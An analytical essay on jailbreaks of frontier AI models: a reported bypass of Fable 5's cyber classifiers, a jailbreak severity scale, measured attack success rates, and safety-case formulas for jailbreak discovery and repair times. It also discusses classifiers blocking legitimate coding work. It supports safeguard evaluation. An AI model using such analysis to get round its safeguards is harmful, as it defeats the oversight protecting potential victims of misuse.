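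Fable 5's classifiers failed to stop the request, but on the available evidence the failure did no harm. If they had worked perfectly, Fable 5 would have fallen back to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The researchers therefore gained almost nothing by getting past the classifiers.

However, Amazon's researchers tested the technique on known and planted flaws, and weaker models can find many flaws of that kind. Their test therefore cannot show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That is true of the reported outputs, but it is less certain that the technique could not expose such an ability.

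The margin defence also depends on when a developer defines the margin. A developer that does so after a bypass can describe almost any embarrassing result as minor. Anthropic's July list sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, with dozens of examples. This makes future disputes easier to judge, though the list would have been more useful if it had been available on 9 June.

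Amazon's finding should not have changed estimates of the safeguards much. The system card had already reported AISI's jailbreak, which covered hacking questions in several areas, along with two task-specific jailbreaks from the bounty and several from Trajectory Labs. Those reports make it hard to accept Anthropic's 12 June statement that it had not received even one concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result, unless the company considered AISI's answers harmless or meant only reports made after the launch. Amazon's finding did show that a bypass could be very easy. AISI's jailbreak had taken experts several hours, while Amazon's approach took almost no skill at jailbreaking.

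The government also had other reasons to act, so its order is a poor measure of how serious the bypass was. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

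Amazon's motives are less clear. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Nobody has explained publicly why Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Amazon had a way to report its finding to Anthropic and used it. What the companies and the government lacked was an agreed way to decide how much the finding mattered. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria:

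- Capability gain is another name for uplift, measured against other AI models as well as ordinary hacking tools. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
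- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published one gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester keeps secret, scores 0.

The total determines a provisional level. Graders may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is 0, however, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring it further.

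This rule largely settles the Amazon case in Anthropic's favour. The technique was easy to use and soon became public, so it would score well on two of the other criteria. But if weaker models can do everything it unlocked, the capability gain is 0 and the other scores don't count. A grader who suspected that the technique would also work on harder flaws would have to show it.

A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on when it is assigned. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak drops from serious to informational once ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Ratings could fall quickly, since AISI found leading open-weight models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. They could also rise, because the same jailbreak may unlock more capabilities on the developer's next model.

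It makes sense to measure jailbreaks against existing tools, since a developer has limited time and should first fix the jailbreaks that help attackers most. But the comparison includes other companies' models, so the scale can't measure how much risk the models create together. Suppose five developers release equally dangerous models, each with a working jailbreak. Graders could rate each jailbreak "informational" because an attacker could get the same help from the other four models, even though hackers would be much better off than before any of the five came out.

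### What the repair cost

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

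The 99% figure applies to one known technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops variations. Even with that technique, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

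Anthropic acknowledges that the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how many more. Before the change, the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure also includes blocks for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If it rose by one percentage point, another 10,000 of every million sessions would include a block. According to the open letter's signatories, the original safeguards were already so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

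Days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had got worse, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*. More frequent switches to Opus 4.8 could have given them that impression, but their complaints are weak evidence about the cause.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The retrained classifier supports much of that prediction, because Anthropic blocked the technique only by also blocking more of the ordinary work that resembles it. Attackers probably lost very little, since Opus 4.8 now answers the blocked requests and can find the same flaws. The fix is more valuable if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, which Amazon's test could not show.

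To get the controls lifted, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how Anthropic releases future ones, Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic says it will give government testers earlier access to both its models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help them. That should increase expert testing before a release, which AISI's first few hours with Fable 5 suggest is worthwhile.

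In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Such policymaking can also affect testing. If a minor finding can take a product off the market, companies have a reason to discourage outsiders from looking for one, although Anthropic has so far encouraged them to look.

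### Testing after the return

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of the model and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its earlier bounties had asked entrants to get a model to answer a set list of questions. The new programme accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks that researchers have already found, so it could reveal attacks that Anthropic had not thought to test for.

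On 30 June, three weeks after Fable 5's release, Anthropic said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. This is consistent with the forecast that the safeguards would last several days, but the public had access for only the first three days of those three weeks. Anthropic said that expert researchers were still attacking the model, but did not say how many hours they had spent or how far they had got. The forecast would have been much easier to check if it had been stated in expert hours, with a threshold for failure.

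An independent test supports Anthropic's claim that it made it harder to get help with hacking. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an open-weight model to attack Claude models automatically with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. On cybersecurity requests, two kinds of attack succeeded 134 times in about 1,450 attempts on Opus 4.8 (9.24%) and four times on Fable 5 (0.28%).

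Across all ten kinds of harm in the test, the gap was much smaller, with rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, the stronger of the two attacks succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. Fable 5's advantage against that attack therefore came almost entirely from answering less often. Withholding an answer is a valid way for a safeguard to succeed, since it leaves the attacker with nothing to use. But the test included no harmless requests, so it did not measure how many legitimate users would also have gone without an answer.

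Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 in September, did worse than either older model, at 8.19% overall but only 1.17% on cybersecurity. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, which may explain part of the increase.

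## From test results to a claim about risk, and how long it holds

Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of expert attack. To turn that into a level of risk, a developer has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) goes through these steps for an imaginary developer.

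Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low, as the developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper does.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

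The developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The argument covers only novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer relies on experts' interpretation of the assistant's capability tests to support the claim that it adds no serious risk in any other way.

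The process starts with red-teaming. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would plausibly need answered, and testers try to get the answers by any route they like. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours, because actual bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A second team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

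The result is useful only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The developer therefore hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure no tester owns shares in the company.

The next step converts hours into harm. With an unguarded assistant, a novice who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day would take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of jailbreaking, which is the quantity the red team measured. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice then has the same chance of success as before, only later:

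p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R for the guarded assistant and for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with its threshold.

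Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten novices a year each work for 100 days, a success causes $10 billion of damage, and the developer will accept up to $1 billion a year in added expected damage.

| Situation | Chance of success per novice | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $100 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | $2 billion |
| Jailbreaking takes 60 of the 100 days | 0.5% | $500 million |
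| Jailbreaking takes 30 of the 100 days | 1.2% | $1.2 billion |

In the third row, a novice can use three answers a day and needs half a day of jailbreaking for each one. In 100 days they get 120 answers, which would have taken 40 days without safeguards. The assistant adds $400 million a year to expected damage, so the developer can release it. If better techniques cut the jailbreaking to 30 days, the assistant would add $1.1 billion, which is too much.

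The formula can understate risk when safeguards are very strong. If jailbreaking took up 99 of the 100 days, novices would make almost no progress, and their calculated chance of success could fall below the 0.1% they would have had with no assistant. Releasing the assistant would then appear to reduce the risk. This happens because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep sending the same requests however long each one takes, whereas a sensible novice would give up on the assistant. A developer could correct this by using the chance of success without an assistant as a minimum.

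Most of the inputs are matters of judgement:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time testers need to get requests answered | Red-team measurement |
| Time lost to bans | A second team's measurement, adjusted by experts |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and useful answers per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgement |
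| Number of attempts, attackers' persistence and damage per success | Expert judgement |
| Acceptable level of harm | The developer's choice |

Even the first row depends on a judgement that the requests represent what novices would ask for. The number of attempts matters as much as anything the red team finds. If thirty novices a year tried instead of ten, the added damage would rise from $400 million to $1.2 billion, and the developer would have to withhold the assistant even though the test results were the same.

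The share of added harm that the safeguards prevent is more reliable, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out. In the example, this share is (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 − 0.1), or 79%. A developer can use it to compare two sets of safeguards, but not to judge whether the remaining 21% is acceptable.

### A condition for keeping pace

All of this describes the assistant on the day of release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the safety case, points out that new ways of evading safeguards will emerge during deployment and that more people will try to find them. Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the safeguards would have to improve. If N attackers each spend h hours a year looking for jailbreaks, and each discovery takes an average of T hours of their combined work, they should find about

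N × h / T

jailbreaks a year. For this number not to rise, T has to grow at least as fast as N × h, the total hostile effort.

| Invented case | Calculation | Jailbreaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attackers spend ten hours each, and T is 500 hours | 1,000 × 10 / 500 | 20 |
| Bans cut the usable hours tenfold | 1,000 × 1 / 500 | 2 |
| Bans remain, but effort triples and automation makes each hour five times as productive | 3,000 × 1 × 5 / 500 | 30 |

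To get from 30 jailbreaks found a year back to 2, the developer would have to make them fifteen times as hard to find. Even two a year is a lot if one could lead to a disaster. If discoveries happen at random and average two a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−2), or about 14%.

A modest difference in growth rates also compounds. If hostile effort doubled every year while T grew by 50%, discoveries would rise by a third each year and more than quadruple in five years.

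T is a pooled figure, so the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public challenge are a better guide to it than the seven hours Davies reported.

A single average can also hide the few attackers who find most of the jailbreaks. Suppose that 990 amateurs need 5,000 hours per jailbreak, that ten experts need 20, and that everyone spends ten hours. The amateurs will find about two jailbreaks and the experts five. A developer who averaged the 1,000 people's times would get a T of about 4,950 hours and expect two jailbreaks instead of seven. Making the system twice as hard for amateurs to jailbreak would prevent only one of the seven.

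The effort behind automated attacks is more naturally measured in money than in hours. The *AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's software in July 2026 at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, $1,000 would buy about 17 jailbreaks of Grok and between three and four of Gemini. The rates would not hold for long, because the software combines a limited set of known techniques and would eventually run out of new combinations. But at these prices, the number of attackers with enough skill or money hardly limits how many jailbreaks are found.

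### What happens when a jailbreak spreads

The harm from a jailbreak depends on how many people use it and for how long, which N × h / T leaves out. Twenty private jailbreaks that each serve one person for 30 days provide 600 person-days of access, while one public jailbreak that 1,000 people use for three days provides 3,000. A developer could therefore cut the number of jailbreaks discovered from 20 to one and still see more misuse.

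*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how someone discovers a successful jailbreak, others promote it on social platforms, and many people then adopt it. Its 3,900 examples date from 2023 and come from a website that listed jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about attacks that people kept to themselves. People also share some jailbreaks where developers are unlikely to see them. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

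In the safety case, a public universal jailbreak reduces E(r) to almost nothing for everyone who has it. With the invented numbers above, the added damage would eventually rise from $400 million to $1.9 billion a year, the same as for an assistant with no safeguards. The rise would take time because novices need months to finish a project. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer in their safety case promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be before the risk crossed the threshold.

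That month starts when the developer identifies the problem, but the three months start when the jailbreak appears. If the developer took more than two months to notice, it could miss the deadline even if it kept its promise. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. If it did, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

A developer can compensate for more jailbreak discoveries by fixing each jailbreak faster. If attackers find 30 jailbreaks a year and each works for a month, an average of about 2.5 will work at any given time. If each works for only a day, the average falls to about 0.08. If L is the average time a jailbreak works, a developer keeps pace as long as N × h × L / T does not grow.

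The average life depends heavily on jailbreaks that nobody reports. Suppose the developer repairs 27 of the 30 within a day, but three stay secret for 180 days. Those three account for 95% of the total time that jailbreaks work. Faster repair would then barely shorten the average, and the developer would do better to spend money on detection. The hypothetical developer in the safety case does both: it updates its models every 24 hours against new jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls below what a novice might pay.

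### How fast developers can repair jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence could block a whole type of jailbreak given very few examples. They used six types of attack on three models, the most capable being GPT-4o. In the most successful method, a language model wrote 1,000 attempted imitations of each type of jailbreak, and the researchers trained an input classifier on them. With only one example of each type to work from, this method cut the success rate of attacks of the same type by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

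Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both sets. Adding the imitations reduced this to about 1.3%.

A fifteenfold reduction would cancel out the fifteenfold increase in the last row of the table of invented cases only if it applied to every jailbreak that attackers might find. Peng and colleagues measured it on variants of attacks that the defence had already seen, and they chose the variants in advance. A real attacker would try the repaired system and adjust. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and don't measure how long that takes. They add that fast repair may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

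Outsiders can't check how quickly developers repair jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. When Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. Google has said that fixing such issues takes long-term work across disciplines, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute this. They want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, which would supply part of L. The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks from the suspension, but Anthropic had taken the model offline, so that case is weak evidence of how long repairs take when a model is in use.

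Better figures on repair times exist for ordinary software, though they are only a rough guide to jailbreaks. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that maintainers of servers connecting AI models to outside tools took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. Unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. If jailbreak repairs took as long as the completed fixes, the average repair would miss the one-month deadline in the safety case. A large company with staff on call can probably retrain a classifier faster.

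Some repairs are also incomplete. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that Linux developers discovered most of their incomplete security fixes within 50 to 200 days, but one lasted 1,564 days. These figures leave out incomplete fixes that nobody has found yet. The study also found that the delays have become shorter over the years and suggests that incomplete fixes may now be easier to uncover. However, recent delays would look short in any case, because a fix made last year cannot yet have remained incomplete for four years.

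The most direct evidence that jailbreaks recur comes from expert testers. AISI repeatedly succeeded in jailbreaking GPT-5.6 between OpenAI's fixes, and Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an old attack to Fable 5's launch safeguards. A fix that delays experts by only a few hours or days does little to raise T for the people who find most jailbreaks.

### When developers have to test again

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step process. The developer first states what its safeguards have to prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, including measures that keep the others effective over time. Next it collects evidence that they work, and outside organisations either produce some of that evidence or check it. Fourth, it makes a plan to reassess the safeguards regularly.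 Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. Under this process, a good test result is therefore not enough for release unless the developer also plans to repeat the test.

The post doesn't specify how often to repeat it. In an earlier account of its work, from October 2024, AISI listed some events that call for new tests. They include new kinds of access, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, and developments elsewhere, such as new software for building agents or a newly discovered way around safeguards. The list is sensible because it covers changes in what attackers can do as well as changes the developer makes.

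Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories must set acceptable levels of risk in advance and keep their models below those levels, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must complete the whole process of identifying, analysing and reducing risks before they release a new model or significantly update an existing one.

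A rule tied to releases and updates misses increases in risk that happen when the developer has changed nothing, such as when someone posts a universal jailbreak six months after a release. The duty to keep risk below a set level should cover that case, but only if the company is looking for such jailbreaks. The rule also depends on which changes count as significant, since a new tool or a retrained classifier could change the time to jailbreak more than a new version of the model does.

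Twelve AI developers also made commitments in safety frameworks they published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. New laws increasingly include the frameworks in their reporting requirements, so if a developer doesn't specify when it will retest, its legal duty to do so could be equally unclear.

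The frameworks have not produced a shared standard for safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards in different products. It also recommends that they explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Without a standard, developers have a lot of freedom to decide that an old result still applies.

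Independent testers can reduce that freedom a little. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out and to revise its methods as attacks and safeguards develop. Because the updates follow model releases, they could miss changes made to safeguards between releases.

### Whether the inputs are too uncertain

A critic could reasonably say that a formula with this many guesses is not evidence of low risk. Clymer and colleagues themselves call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Even the inputs based on capability tests are shaky. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach top scores on the public biology tests, and that it is hard to know what those scores imply about real weapons. Developers reveal so little about most of their other biology tests that outsiders can't judge them. *AI Companies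 Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) adds that testing a model without safeguards only approximates the worst case, because testers may not bring out everything it can do.

Multiplying uncertain numbers gives a result that is more uncertain than any of them. Suppose three of the inputs could each be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be about fifty times too high or too low. For the invented estimate of $400 million, the true figure could then be anywhere from $8 million to $20 billion, and the $1 billion threshold falls well inside that range.

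Using cautious values for every input doesn't solve this. If three inputs are each ten times too pessimistic, the estimate comes out 1,000 times too high, and hardly any useful model would pass. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The argument for using such risk models anyway is that a developer can't avoid these judgements. A company that releases a dangerous AI model because testers needed six hours to break it has already made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they will persist. If it writes those assumptions down, a critic can argue that thirty people a year would try, not ten, and everyone can see that this would reverse the decision. This only works if the company publishes its inputs, because it could adjust private ones until the estimated risk was low enough for release.

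A developer can also use the model to decide before release when it will restrict access. In the invented example, the added damage reaches $1 billion when jailbreaking takes about 34 of the novice's 100 days instead of 60, so the developer could commit to restricting access if the red team's figure falls close to 34. This trigger depends on the guesses used in the model. With thirty attempts a year, for example, the assistant would have been over the limit from the start.

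The pace condition needs fewer guesses because it deals only with changes. If hostile effort has doubled since the last test, T must have doubled too, however much damage a successful attack would do. A developer could estimate T by repeating the same bounty with comparable testers, and could watch for growth in hostile effort by counting blocked requests and banned accounts. These counts would miss attackers who avoid detection, and would also rise if the classifiers got better at catching people. A rise would still give the developer a reason to retest between releases.

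These models therefore seem more useful for deciding when to test again than for proving that the risk is low. They work best for slow projects by novices, such as the biological ones that worry OpenAI, because a developer may have weeks to find and repair a jailbreak before anyone can finish. Hacking can do harm much faster, and the attackers are often experts. Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of threats that develop too quickly for repairs. For those, the developer has to rely mostly on safeguards that hold from the first day, or on limiting the most dangerous capabilities to users it has vetted.
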